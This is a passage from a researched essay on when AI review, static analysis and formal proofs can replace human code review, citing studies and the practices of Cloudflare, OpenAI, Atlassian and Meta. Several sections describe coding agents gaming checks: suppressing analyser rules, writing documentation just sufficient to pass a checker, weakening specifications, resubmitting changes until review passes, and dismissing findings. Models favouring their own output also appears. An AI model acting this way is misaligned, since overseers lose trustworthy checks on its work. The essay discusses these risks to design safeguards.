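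Newer scanners may do better, but published evaluations are weak evidence that they do. *Many Tools, Few Exploitable Vulnerabilities* (Hermann, Peldszus and Berger, 2026) surveyed 246 security analysers. It found that most target a limited set of weaknesses, that the vulnerabilities they detect are rarely exploitable, and that their developers tested them on benchmarks too small for a robust assessment.

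### Warnings on agent-written code

Rabbi, Turzo and colleagues (2026), in *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests*, used the scanner Semgrep to check code before and after 675 security-related changes by coding agents, mostly from the first seven months of 2025. They kept only the new findings, and Semgrep flagged 15.4% of the changes.

Whether Semgrep flagged a change had almost no relation to whether people merged it. The results for the five agents imply that it flagged 51 of the 354 merged changes (14%) and 29 of the 219 rejected ones (13%). If it had been a gate, and each rejection counted as a reviewer's block, its miss rate would have been 87% and its over-block rate 14%. But projects often rejected these changes for inactivity or missing tests, which no security scanner would detect. Someone would also have to read the 51 flagged changes that merged to find out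 whether any contain real vulnerabilities that reviewers overlooked.

*The Quiet Contributions* (2026) examined agent-written pull requests that attracted no discussion and reached a similar result. It found that 98.53% of them caused no net change in the number of vulnerabilities, and that their effect on security did not influence whether projects accepted them. However, a pull request with no net change may still have fixed one vulnerability and added another.

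Scanners may have more to catch in agent-written code than in human-written code. Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, tracked 182 open-source repositories from May 2025 to May 2026 and ran Semgrep and a dependency scanner on the code before and after every commit. Agent-written commits introduced more security weaknesses and more vulnerable dependencies than human-written ones, and agent-written lines needed later corrective work at a 46% higher rate. The maintenance burden of agent-written code was about 6% higher for each additional 10 percentage points of a project's changes that merged without review. This is only a correlation, and projects that skip review may be careless in other ways.

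### Why each rule needs its own calibration

A scanner's average can hide both rules that match reviewers perfectly and rules that hardly work. Singh and colleagues found that six of the 21 PMD rules that gave warnings did so only where a reviewer had made the same comment. One of the six flags Java code that compares text with `==`, a mistake with one correct fix that requires no knowledge of the project. But there were only 43 matches in total, so most of these rules had probably fired just a few times.

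Charoenwet and colleagues describe the opposite case. CodeQL had rules for insecure connections, but they matched particular text patterns or functions from one encryption library, OpenSSL. The vulnerable code checked certificates through Windows functions, so CodeQL gave no warning. A team that reads only the rule's description would think CodeQL could detect this fault.

Suppose the shop tries three rules on its labelled set.

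| Rule | Changes reviewers blocked for this reason | Of those, flagged by the rule | Other changes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| User input reaches a database query | 12 | 12 | 1 |
| Code that nothing uses | 5 | 4 | 60 |
| Personal data written to a log | 13 | 1 | 0 |
| All three | 30 | 17 | 61 |

Together the rules catch 57% of the objections, but 78% of the changes they flag are ones reviewers didn't block for that reason. Neither figure describes any single rule. The shop could let the first rule block merges, keep the second as a warning that the agent sees, and have people keep looking for personal data in logs.

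A severity threshold doesn't solve this problem. *Automating Static Code Analysis Through CI/CD Pipeline Integration* (2026) describes an organisation that ran the analyser SonarQube nightly for a few months before making it a merge gate. The trial period was sensible, but the gate rejects a change only if it introduces more than one fault of the highest severity, "blocker", or more than two of the next, "critical". A change with one blocker fault and two critical ones can therefore merge, no matter how reliable the rules that found them are.

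### Promoting a rule and dropping a question

A team can turn a warning into a gate as follows:

1. Pick one narrow question that reviewers ask, such as whether user input reaches a database query, and the rule that should answer it.
2. Run the rule on the labelled set and compare its findings with the reviewers' reasons and the lines they cited.
3. Plant variants of the fault, using every database library and coding style in the codebase.
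4. Run the rule as a warning on new changes for a few weeks, counting only findings that the change introduces, and have someone judge each one.
5. Turn on blocking if the over-blocks cost less than the reviews the rule replaces.
6. Keep asking reviewers the question for a further period, then remove it from their checklist if they find nothing that the rule missed.

The third step matters because real faults of one kind are scarce. A rule that catches 12 out of 12 faults could still miss up to 22% of faults of that kind, by the method used earlier for audits with no bad changes. For the same reason, a quiet month in the last step proves little if no agent wrote a dangerous query in that time.

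Many analysers let a programmer switch off a rule for a line of code by adding a comment. If a coding agent can write that comment, it can pass the check without fixing anything, so a person should approve every exception and every edit to the rules. Agents may also satisfy a rule without meeting its purpose. One reviewer in Gunawardena and colleagues' data complained of documentation with "just enough here to pass checkstyle", a style checker. A rule can confirm that documentation exists, but reviewers would still have to judge whether it is useful.

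The team should rerun the planted variants whenever it adopts a new library or updates the scanner. If the rule starts to miss them, the team should put the question back on the reviewers' checklist. Once reviewers stop asking the questions, someone has to be responsible for the rules, whatever their job title. Aviator proposes a dedicated "automated verification engineer" who treats each failure as a reason to improve the checks.

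### What a proof guarantees

Formal verification goes beyond looking for known faults. The programmer writes a *specification*, a precise statement of what the code must do, and a program called a verifier checks a mathematical proof that the code meets it for every permitted input. This function is in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier:

```dafny
method Sort(a: seq<int>) returns (r: seq<int>)
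  ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |r| ==> r[i] <= r[j]
{
  r := [];
}
```

The line that begins with `ensures` is the specification. It requires that no number in the result `r` be greater than a later one. The code ignores its input and returns an empty list, which contains no numbers out of order, so the proof succeeds. The specification lacks a second line:

```dafny
  ensures multiset(r) == multiset(a)
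```

This requires the result to contain the same numbers as the input, each the same number of times. Requiring only the same length wouldn't be enough, since a function could then return a list of zeros.

With both lines in place, reviewers don't have to read the code to find out whether it sorts correctly. They also don't have to check the intermediate statements that the verifier requires for loops, because an error there makes the proof fail. They review the specification instead, which is often shorter than the code. They still need to look for problems the proof doesn't cover, such as code that runs too slowly or duplicates a function the organization already has.

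The guarantee also assumes that the verifier and compiler work correctly, that any unverified database or library behaves as described, and that callers meet the function's preconditions. If an agent adds the precondition that the input list is empty, the faulty sort above satisfies even the complete specification, and unverified code can still call it with a non-empty list. Verifiers also accept statements without proof if the programmer marks them as assumed, with `assume` in Dafny or `sorry` in the proof language Lean. A gate should reject both, and a person should approve any edit to a specification.

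### Testing the specification

A team can calibrate a specification the way it would calibrate a test suite, by trying it on programs known to be wrong. For a sorting function, these programs might return an empty list, a list of zeros, or the right numbers with duplicates removed. Each wrong program that the specification allows is a miss. The team should also confirm that the specification accepts correct results, because one that is too strict will block good code.

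Reviewers may disagree about what the specification should contain, as they did in the *Fidelity Probes* experiment. A proof cannot settle that.

Amazon's Cedar, a language for writing rules about who may access what, is a well-documented industrial case. *How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) describes how the team wrote a simple, executable model of the system and proved properties of the model. They wrote the production code separately, in Rust, and used randomly generated inputs to check that it gave the same answers as the model. Work on the proofs exposed four bugs in the component that checks access rules for errors, and random testing exposed another 21 across the system. The proofs apply to the model, so confidence in the production code also depends on those tests. The report comes from the team that built Cedar and does not compare the project with a similar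 one that relied on review alone.

AI systems have made proofs easier to produce. *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could write code that provably met finished specifications. The models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus, a verifier for Rust, and 27% in Lean. The tasks differed between languages, and newer models would probably score higher.

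Writing the specification is a separate difficulty. *VERINA* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested models on writing code, specifications and proofs for 189 programming tasks in Lean. With one attempt per task, the best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, wrote correct code for 61.4% and a proof for 3.6%. Only 51.0% of its specifications were sound and complete, meaning roughly neither too weak nor too strong. The proof rate is surely out of date, and the specification rate may be too. But the verifier rejects an attempt when the model fails to find a proof, while a specification that is too weak makes the proof easier.

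People also write specifications that incorrect programs can satisfy. *Clover* (Sun, Sheng and colleagues, 2023) presents a tool that checks whether code, specification and plain-language description agree. The tool found six incorrect programs among 50 that researchers had written by hand and verified in Dafny. If the verifier was right about all 50, the specifications for those six must have allowed the errors.

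## AI reviewers as substitutes for human reviewers

Tests, static analysis and proofs mostly catch faults that somebody anticipated. An AI reviewer can also flag problems that no rule covers, such as a duplicate spreadsheet function or a column of phone numbers, so it looks like the closest substitute for a human reviewer. Teams use AI reviewers for three jobs, and each needs separate evidence that the reviewer can do it.

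| Job | What the model produces | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|
| Commenting | Remarks on particular lines | People judge the remarks correct and act on them |
| Estimating risk | A score or class for the whole change | Changes with high scores do more harm than changes with low ones |
| Approving | A decision that the change may merge | The model approves few of the changes that reviewers would block |

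Vercel uses a model to estimate risk, and Meta combines a risk score with an automatic reviewer. A model can estimate the risk of a change without finding any faults in it, so a change to a help page can be rated low-risk and still be wrong.

Useful comments don't show that a model can approve changes either. The rate at which authors accept comments doesn't measure how many faults the reviewer missed. Suppose 20 of 100 changes contain a serious fault. An AI reviewer comments on ten changes, every comment is correct, and four of them identify a serious fault. The authors fix every problem it raises, so the acceptance rate is 100%. But if the team let the model approve every change in which it found nothing serious, 16 of the 20 faulty changes would merge, a miss rate of 80%.

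### How Cloudflare's reviewers reach a decision

Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) describes the system the company uses to review its internal code. When an engineer opens a change, the system filters out generated files and assigns the change to a tier. A change of up to ten lines gets a coordinator and one general reviewer, and a change of up to 100 lines gets four agents. Larger changes, and any that touch security-sensitive files, get up to seven specialised reviewers. These cover security, performance, code quality, documentation, releases, internal engineering rules, and whether the repository's instructions for coding agents are up to date.

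Each specialist can search the codebase and labels its findings critical, warning or suggestion. Its instructions list what to report and what to ignore. The security reviewer, for example, leaves out risks that depend on unlikely conditions. The coordinator then merges duplicates, reassesses severity, discards findings it considers speculative or wrong, and applies fixed rules.

| Findings that remain | Decision |
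|---|---|
| None, or only suggestions | Approve |
| Some warnings, but no risk to production | Approve with comments |
| Several warnings that suggest a pattern of risk | Withdraw any earlier approval |
| A critical finding or a risk to production | Block |

Cloudflare deliberately biased these rules towards approval. A human reviewer can also force an approval by commenting "break glass", for instance to release an urgent fix.

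Between 10 March and 9 April 2026, Cloudflare's AI review system completed 131,246 reviews of 48,095 changes in 5,169 repositories. The median review took 3 minutes 39 seconds, and the average cost was $1.19. Reviews produced about 1.2 findings each, a number Cloudflare deliberately kept low. These figures measure activity, speed and cost. The severity counts rely on labels the models assigned. Cloudflare wrongly says that the security reviewer had the highest share of critical findings, at 4%, but its table gives the code-quality reviewer 8.6%.

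Engineers used "break glass" 288 times, or on 0.6% of changes. To estimate the over-block rate, these overrides should be compared with the number of blocked changes, not with all changes. If the system blocked 5% of changes, engineers overrode about one block in eight. Other engineers may have complied with a mistaken finding because that was quicker than arguing. The published figures don't count the problems the system failed to catch.

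The system treats a finding as resolved when the code's author replies "won't fix" or "acknowledged". That is reasonable when the author is an engineer who is accountable for the code, but it would be dangerous with a coding agent, which could use the rule to dismiss objections to its own work.

Cloudflare does not regard the AI review system as a replacement for human review. It reports that the AI reviewers struggle with the reasons behind a design, effects on other systems, and bugs that depend on timing.

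### What studies of working reviewers measured

OpenAI trained its reviewer to make fewer but more reliable comments. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, explain that engineers stop using a tool that raises too many false alarms. The team therefore gave up some recall (the share of real faults found) to gain precision (the share of findings that are right). It wanted findings that maximise this quantity:

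P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

The best balance between missed faults and false alarms depends on what happens when the AI reviewer reports nothing. If a colleague still reads the change, leaving out a doubtful finding does little harm, because she may notice the fault herself. If the change is approved without anyone reading it, a correct finding prevents the harm the fault would have done in production, so many more doubtful findings are worth reporting. OpenAI draws a similar distinction between its commenting reviewer and the checks it uses to train coding models, which aim to catch as many mistakes as possible, so false alarms are acceptable. A reviewer that approves changes itself and sends the ones it blocks to a person is more like those training checks than the commenting reviewer.

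At OpenAI, authors changed their code after 52.7% of the AI reviewer's comments. The reviewer commented on 36% of the changes written entirely by Codex, and 46% of those comments led to an edit, compared with 53% of comments on human-written changes. The other 64% of Codex's changes drew no comment, and OpenAI does not report how many of them contained faults.

Trębacz and colleagues measured recall, but only on issues that an earlier AI reviewer had raised and people had confirmed. That set can't include a fault that both the earlier and newer reviewers overlook, so the test probably underestimates misses. Recall was consistently lower on Codex-written code than on human-written code, and it fell faster on Codex-written code when the researchers gave the reviewer less computation. They also report fewer bug fixes after merging, without giving a figure, and warn teams not to treat a clean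 review as a guarantee.

*RovoDev Code Reviewer* (Tantithamthavorn, Zou and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet writes review comments, a second model removes factually wrong ones, and a small classifier removes vague ones. Atlassian, which makes software for managing projects and code, evaluated the system for a year in more than 1,900 of its repositories. The system made over 54,000 comments. Developers changed the code after 38.70% of them, compared with 44.45% of human comments. The median time per change fell by 30.8%, and the number of human comments fell by 35.6%.

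The evaluation on live changes counted what happened to posted comments, so it contains no miss rate. The fall in human comments could mean that the AI reviewer raised the same points first, or that people read less carefully once it had commented. Atlassian trained the classifier on more than 50,000 earlier comments, labelled by whether they had led to an edit. A classifier trained this way could raise the acceptance rate while discarding a serious warning that doesn't resemble comments authors acted on before.

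Evidence from public repositories is less favourable to AI reviewers. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues, 2026) compared agent-written changes that had received comments but no formal verdict. Projects merged 45.20% of the 281 changes that only automated reviewers had commented on, and 68.37% of the 1,176 that only people had. This difference may not mean that the automated reviews were worse, because people may comment mainly on changes they already want, and a strict reviewer could lower the merge rate by finding real faults.

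The study also examined 98 changes that only automated reviewers had commented on and that projects closed without merging, using keywords to identify important comments. In 60.2% of these changes, fewer than about a third of the comments were important by this measure. Chowdhury and colleagues conclude that noisy comments contribute to abandonment, but they did not run the same count on merged changes. The automated reviewers also included conventional security scanners. The study did not measure how many problems reviewers missed, and no change in its data had an approval or a formal request for changes from an automated reviewer alone.

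### Benchmarks that count missed bugs

A benchmark can measure misses directly by giving reviewers changes with known bugs. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, built one from 1,000 changes in 98 open-source repositories. In half of the changes, a human reviewer pointed out the bug and the change's author fixed it before merging. In the other half, somebody reported the bug after the merge, and the researchers traced it back to the change.

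Each AI reviewer received the codebase as it stood at the time, with no warning that the change contained a bug, and ranked its findings by severity. Three models then voted on whether a finding matched the known bug. The table shows the share of bugs missing from each reviewer's first five findings.

| Model | Missed bugs that people found before the merge | Missed bugs that people found after the merge |
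|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 20.4% | 35.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 30.0% | 53.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.4% | 51.0% |
| GPT-5 mini | 45.3% | 66.6% |

The first column of results is among the closest published figures to a miss rate against human reviewers. It covers only bugs, so an AI reviewer could score well and still miss every objection to duplicated code or an unwanted feature. The best model produced about six findings per change, so a gate that blocked on any finding would block nearly every change. If only the top finding counted, Opus 5 would miss 51.7% of the bugs that human reviewers caught. The benchmark contains no clean changes, so it can't show what over-block rate a team would have to accept for a given miss rate.

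Yang and colleagues also give human reviewers a catch rate of 50%, but only because they built the benchmark so that half its bugs were ones reviewers had caught before the merge. Opus 5's overall rate of 71.9% is therefore not evidence that it reviews better than people. Together, Opus 5 and the human reviewers would catch 82.1% of the bugs. Compared with the AI reviewers, people did relatively better on maintainability problems and relatively worse on severe bugs.

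For the same models, detection fell by up to 25.5% on 800 changes from two very large private repositories. Only 22.8% of the bugs there were visible in the edited lines, compared with 46.1% in the open-source set. Finding the rest required knowing the project, checking other files or running the code. A team that relies on a public benchmark may therefore overestimate how well an AI reviewer will handle its own code. Within the open-source set, larger changes and bug fixes were also harder to review.

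*CR-Bench-v2* shows that an AI reviewer can write mostly useful comments and still miss most defects. The benchmark's verified set contains 174 changes, each with one known defect. Of the comments made by Google's Gemini Code Assist, 78.0% were useful, but it found only 8.1% of the defects. The best systems found about a third, though they used older models than Yang and colleagues' best reviewers. GPT-5 mini, which appears in both studies, found 33.7% of the defects in *CR-Bench-v2* when it could revise its own review, and 33.4% of the post-merge bugs in Yang and colleagues' set. Newer models therefore seem to explain much of the difference between the two studies' headline figures.

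Monperrus cites evidence that AI reviewers find the same categories of defect as people. This is weak evidence that AI reviewers should approve changes, because a reviewer can find some defects in every category and still miss most of them.

### Whether a second model gives a second opinion

An AI reviewer adds little if it makes the same mistakes as the model that wrote the code. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether people working independently make the same programming mistakes in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Students at two universities independently wrote 27 programs from one specification for a missile-defence task, and Knight and Leveson ran every program on a million inputs. Each program was right more than 99% of the time. Yet at least two programs failed on the same input in 1,255 cases, far more than expected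 if their errors were independent. Several programmers had compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which can give the wrong answer at limited precision.

Language models may have more in common than those students did, because they learn from overlapping data. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models from the same provider made more similar errors, but large, accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different providers.

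Models can also favour their own work. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) found that models scored their own summaries higher than other summaries that people considered equally good. Neither study involved code review, so the size of the effect there is uncertain.

AI products often review their own output. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (Selvanayagam and Ghaleb, 2026) identified 248,641 agent-written changes with an AI review, and in 84% of them the same product had written and reviewed the code. Three of the four products compared left 58% to 65% more comments per change on their own code than on other products' code. Simple favouritism would predict fewer comments on their own code, but a minority of heavily commented changes accounted for the difference, and the two groups of changes were not comparable. The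 study did not check whether comments were correct or count missed faults, and it could not determine which models the products used.

OpenAI uses the same underlying model to write code and to review it. The reviewer's lower recall on Codex-written code could mean that the model misses the same faults in both roles, or that the faults remaining in Codex's code are harder to find. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb propose an experiment that could distinguish between these explanations. Researchers would plant known defects and compare reviewers that use the same model as the author, a related model and an unrelated one. A team can run this experiment on its own code before choosing a reviewer.

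The simplest way to make an AI reviewer more independent is to give it a fresh context, without the conversation in which the coding agent planned and wrote the change. This stops the agent's earlier reasoning from steering the review, but a reviewer that runs on the same model still has the same training. The agent's assumptions can also reach the reviewer through code comments and the description of the change. Yang and colleagues found that reviewers sometimes relied on misleading text of this kind, which an attacker could write deliberately.

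Reviewing code with a different model from the one that wrote it may catch mistakes that are typical of the first model. It won't help if both models work from a task description that leaves out the decision about phone numbers.

A reviewer that can run code gets evidence that doesn't depend on how well it reads code. For example, it could run the shop's export for a customer with no orders and see it fail. Trębacz and colleagues found that access to the whole repository and the ability to run code helped GPT-5 catch more critical issues with fewer false alarms. But a reviewer has to choose what to run, and in Yang and colleagues' experiments Opus 5 ran code in only 9.7% of its steps. A single run can also mislead. Manji reports that an engineer at Bashi AI found a test that failed in three of five local runs after passing on the server.

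### Confidence scores and repeated runs

Some AI reviewers attach a confidence score to each finding. A score of 90% is accurate if about 90 of every 100 findings with that score are right, and a team can check this on its own code. Even an accurate score gives no information about faults the reviewer didn't report.

An AI reviewer that approves changes needs to score each approval. The team can then use selective evaluation, checking the scores against human verdicts and sending low-scoring approvals to a person.

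An AI reviewer's verdicts still need checking, even when its explanations are convincing. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) tested whether models could tell if code met its requirements. They often rejected correct code and also accepted some faulty code. More elaborate prompts could make the models more critical of correct code, or lead them to defend wrong verdicts with persuasive explanations that did not reflect how they had reached those verdicts.

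The same reviewer can also give different verdicts on the same change from one run to the next. Suppose there are 100 faults, of which the shop's reviewer always finds 50, never finds 30, and finds each of the other 20 in half of its runs. One run misses 40 faults on average. If the shop runs the reviewer three times and blocks a change whenever any run flags it, it misses 32.5 on average. An estimate based only on the 40% miss rate, assuming independent runs, would be about six (0.4³ × 100). Extra runs mostly help with faults that the reviewer finds only some of the time, and they also add over-blocks.

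Atlassian trained a ranking model to choose which AI comments to post, partly to reduce randomness. A ranking model can make the selection more consistent, but it can't flag a fault that is missing from the language model's comments in that run.

Variation between runs becomes a bigger problem when a coding agent can resubmit a change until it passes. If the reviewer catches a particular fault in half of its runs, that fault has an 87.5% chance of passing at least once in three attempts without being fixed. Cloudflare's system guards against this by giving the reviewer its earlier findings and requiring it to repeat any that remain unfixed. A team whose reviewer doesn't receive its earlier findings should keep the change blocked until someone confirms the fix or overrules the finding.

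### Calibrating a reviewer that can approve

The team should calibrate the final decision, which determines whether a change merges. It should run the reviewer several times on the first submitted version of each labelled change and record whether the system approves or blocks it each time. If people would block a change and the reviewer approves it in two of five runs, that change counts as 0.4 of a miss. Counting misses this way gives the expected miss rate for a single run. The team should again count blocks for the wrong reason separately.

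If the AI reviewer will see both human-written and agent-written changes, the labelled set needs both, because OpenAI's reviewer did better on human-written code. Yang and colleagues recommend building a benchmark from a team's own bug history, and their figures for private repositories show why. Bugs that human reviewers missed are also useful for testing whether the AI reviewer can do better than the people it would replace.

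A model's agreement with people on clear rules isn't enough to justify letting it approve code in general. In *ProjDevBench* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, a model judged whether submissions broke explicit requirements and matched the majority of human annotators 85.2% of the time, with a kappa of 0.71. Those figures imply that people found a violation in roughly a third to two-thirds of cases, a much higher share than a typical team would see. Neither figure measures how many violations the model missed.

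Calibration applies to a whole configuration, including the model, its instructions and its tools. Yang and colleagues improved detection by 5.8% by encouraging the reviewer to explore more, which raised the cost by 10%. Using several agents improved detection by only 4.7% and cost more than five times as much. A team that adds specialist reviewers, as Cloudflare did, should therefore check that they find more faults than one reviewer with better instructions.

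Newer models aren't always safer replacements. Some models in the study found more bugs overall but missed some that their predecessors had found, and such regressions reached 8.9%. Cloudflare's system can switch automatically to an older model when the usual one is overloaded. A team that lets AI approve changes would have to calibrate the backup model as well, or send changes to a person while the backup is in use. It should also send a change to a person if the AI review times out.

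### Why some firms allow AI approval and others don't

Atlassian's reviewer only comments, and Anthropic's reviewers reportedly do the same. Atlassian leaves the decision to people because they can check a suggestion before accepting it and remain accountable for the result. It wants the AI to handle repetitive points so engineers can concentrate on design. A person can still catch a fault that the AI misses, so Atlassian can favour precision, as OpenAI does.

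That benefit depends on people continuing to read the code. Yang and colleagues cite a controlled study in which AI reviews increased the number of minor issues that expert developers found, but not the number of serious ones, and saved no time. If reviewers follow the AI's comments and skip the rest of the code, the firm has a human approval on record but may be relying mainly on the absence of AI comments as evidence that the rest is sound.

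Customer.io, which makes marketing software, lets its AI reviewer approve changes. In *How we taught AI to approve pull requests (not just review them)*, Bates argues that engineers lose time and attention waiting for routine reviews, while complex changes get too little scrutiny. The system first assesses a change's complexity, then requires more scrutiny if the change touches an area such as security. It considers tests and other safeguards only after those steps, so good tests can't make a complex change count as simple. Architectural and breaking changes always go to a person.

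In one case, the reviewer noticed that a background job would send full user profiles to an outside service that needed only an ID and some activity data. The code was valid and passed its tests. This resembles the shop's problem with phone numbers and shows why a team might prefer an AI reviewer to a fixed set of rules. Bates does not report how many similar faults the reviewer missed.

The AI approves over 60% of Customer.io's changes, and those merge in a median of 33 minutes, compared with 3.5 hours for all changes before the AI began approving them. This comparison exaggerates the gain because the AI approves mostly simple changes, which would probably have merged faster anyway. Bates reports no production incidents in more than 500 AI-approved changes over three months. By the rule of three, the true incident rate could be as high as about 0.6%. Faults can also go unnoticed without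 causing an incident.

Bates and Monperrus both value the consistency of AI review. Monperrus argues that an agent examines a change as carefully at 3 a.m. on a Sunday as on a Monday morning, and can consult far more of the codebase than a person would. Consistency makes a reviewer's misses easier to measure, but it also means a fault the reviewer can't recognise may get through every time. A team of people with different experience has several chances to notice it.

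## Choosing which changes can skip review

Every kind of gate misses some faults, so a team that ends review should start with changes where a missed fault would do little damage. It can sort its changes into risk classes by how much harm a fault could do, how easily the team could undo it, how well the gates cover faults of that kind, and how reliable the source of the change (a person, a coding agent or a tool) has been.

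### Forming the classes

The online shop might sort four kinds of change like this:

| Change | Likely harm from a fault | Can the shop undo it? | Gate coverage | Source's record | Human review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reword a help page | A customer follows wrong instructions | Yes, in minutes | Weak, because no gate checks the meaning | Agent with 400 clean edits | Can end first |
| Rename a function everywhere | A page crashes | Yes, in minutes | Strong, through the type checker and tests | Fixed tool, used for years | Can end first |
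| Change how refunds are calculated | Customers get the wrong amount | Partly, with effort | Good tests for known cases | Agent with 30 clean changes | Stays |
| Add a column to a customer export | Private data reaches the wrong people | No | Weak | Agent with 400 clean edits elsewhere | Stays |

The more harm a change could do and the harder it is to undo, the lower the bad-pass rate has to be. Gate coverage and the source's record only help estimate the actual rate. By the rule of three, 400 clean edits are compatible with a bad-pass rate of up to 0.75%. The shop can accept that rate for help pages, but not for customer exports, because even one disclosure can't be undone.

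A team can move some changes into a lower class by making them easier to undo, for instance by putting a new feature behind a switch that turns it off. Turning the feature off won't unsend emails, restore deleted records or make revealed phone numbers private again.

A change should take the highest class that any part of it falls into. Otherwise an agent could correct a typo and alter the refund calculation in one change, and both would merge unread. The agent that wrote the change should not choose its class or edit the rules that assign it.

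Rules based on file locations are easy to audit but crude. *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (Abreu, Murali and colleagues, 2024) describes how Meta used to have experts list risky parts of its codebase, and changes to those parts had to wait during sensitive periods such as the Black Friday weekend. The lists needed constant updating, and they held back even changes that only edited a comment. A team may accept blocking that many harmless changes where a fault would be irreversible.

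Each class needs its own audit sample, so a small team can audit only a few classes. Vercel uses two risk labels. The team behind Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, also bases human approval on risk, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Outlines its AI-Powered Code Review Process for Claude Code* (2026). Meta has enough changes to audit many more classes, and it has published the most detailed account of how it sorts changes into them.

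### How Meta scores the risk of a change

Meta replaced the experts' lists with the *Diff Risk Score*, which estimates how likely a change is to cause a production incident, such as an outage or a serious privacy, security or billing problem. Abreu and colleagues describe two versions. The older one is a logistic regression, a formula that weighs about a dozen facts, such as how many files the change touches, whether those files were involved in earlier incidents, and how many changes the author has merged. The newer one is a language model trained on past changes, each labelled with whether it caused an incident. It reads the change's title, test plan and code, and the score is the probability it assigns to the "incident" label.

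The researchers tested both versions on 181,052 changes from July to October 2023, of which 305 (0.17%) had caused incidents. The table shows the share of those incidents caused by the changes each version ranked riskiest.

| Changes flagged | Logistic regression | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Riskiest 5% | 18.7% | 26.2% |
| Riskiest 10% | 27.9% | 42.3% |
| Riskiest 50% | 84.6% | 88.5% |

The score clearly separates risky changes from safer ones, but the half of changes the language model ranked safest still caused about 35 incidents, or one per 2,600. The newer version did about as well in a second part of Meta, where the riskiest half contained 88.8% of 160 incidents.

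Meta first used the score to relax code freezes, periods when engineers may not merge changes. Meta's *The state of the research* (2025) reports that during a partner event in 2024, when a freeze would previously have stopped them, engineers merged more than 10,000 changes with "minimal production impact". Meta used the score to decide when those changes could merge, and its normal process still required a colleague to review them.

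Using the same score to decide which changes skip review is riskier, because the model was trained on changes that people had reviewed, so it predicts which changes cause incidents *despite* review. Suppose two experts check every change to the shop's login page and catch nearly all the faults. Login changes would then cause few incidents and could receive low scores, although they are safe only because the experts read them. If the shop stopped reviewing low-scoring changes, the faults those experts had been catching would reach customers. A team that builds its own score should check how often reviewers block low-scoring changes.

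### Four routes to an automatic merge

In May 2026, *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* described RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review), which combines the risk score with other gates. RADAR treats changes differently depending on what produced them. At a threshold of P20, only the 20% of changes with the lowest risk scores qualify, so a lower threshold is stricter.

| Source | What Meta checks about the source | Risk threshold | AI review of each change |
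|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed code transformation | People approve the transformation once | None | No |
| AI-generated transformation | People vet its configuration | P20 | Yes |
| Agent task template | Record over the past 60 days | P20, or P50 for templates on an approved list | Yes |
| Human author | Role, experience and on-call duty | P5 by default | Yes |

A fixed transformation applies one rule, such as replacing an old function call with a new one, everywhere. Checking the rule once makes more sense than checking thousands of identical edits, as long as someone has tested it on unusual code. That testing matters because a fault in the rule will affect every place it is used. Edits written by a language model vary, so RADAR checks each one.

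The task templates belong to RACER, Meta's agent for improving existing code. Mockus, Banga and colleagues (2026) report in *Autonomous Refactoring for Perfective Maintenance at Scale* that engineers had written more than 500 of them. Each template is a structured prompt for one kind of job, such as removing unused code or simplifying a complicated function. Human review was still the main control on RACER's output at that stage, and reviewers faced what the researchers call a "wall of diffs".

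Before its changes can merge without review, a template must have caused no incidents in the past 60 days. It also needs few reverts, few rejections by human reviewers, and a minimum number of merged changes. Meta doesn't publish that minimum, though it largely determines how much a clean record shows. A template that causes incidents at the 2023 average rate of 0.17% has an 84% chance of causing none over 100 changes, and a 36% chance over 600. To show with 95% confidence that its rate is below that average, a template would need about 1,800 changes without an incident.

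Daily merge limits restrict the damage a faulty template can do before someone notices. They range from 10 to 2,000 changes per template, and Meta raises the limit for templates with a good record. A limit of 10 also means evidence accumulates slowly, because it allows only 600 unreviewed merges in 60 days.

A template's record may also look better than it should if people have been correcting its output. Mockus and colleagues found that engineers had altered the code in 65% of the merged changes that RACER initiated. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* reports a lower figure for RACER, with 41% of changes needing human revision. RADAR's published criteria count rejections but not these edits. A team that copies the 60-day rule should therefore count any change that a reviewer had to correct as a failure of the template. Otherwise, the record will reflect the combined work of the agent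 and the reviewer.

Human authors face the strictest risk threshold, perhaps because a person can submit any kind of change, while each template makes only one kind. They must have a suitable role or more than ten merged changes in the past year. They must also belong to an on-call rotation, so that someone is available if the code fails. Interns must have been employed for at least 60 days. A change that passes RADAR's first set of checks can merge before a human reviews it. If it also meets stricter criteria, RADAR waives the later review. The author can still choose to wait for a reviewer before merging.

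Some changes can't use the automatic routes. RADAR's standard exclusions cover open-source code, code subject to US rules on financial reporting, and code that requires additional reviews. Meta keeps a list of banned templates, including those that have caused incidents, and excludes templates with certain words in their names, such as "test", so that agents don't change the test infrastructure unsupervised. For human-written changes, Meta keeps lists of forbidden files and phrases, and a change that a reviewer has already rejected can't qualify.

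PyTorch, an open-source machine-learning library, now lets an AI reviewer approve changes from its maintainers through a system modelled on RADAR, according to InfoQ's *Meta Brings Code Review Auto-Approval More Mainstream with PyTorch GreenLight* (2026).

### One change through every stage

Consider an invented example in which RACER deletes a function for formatting dates that nothing seems to use.

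| Stage | What RADAR checks | Result for this change |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Whether a person or a bot wrote it, and which kind of bot | RACER, using the template for unused code |
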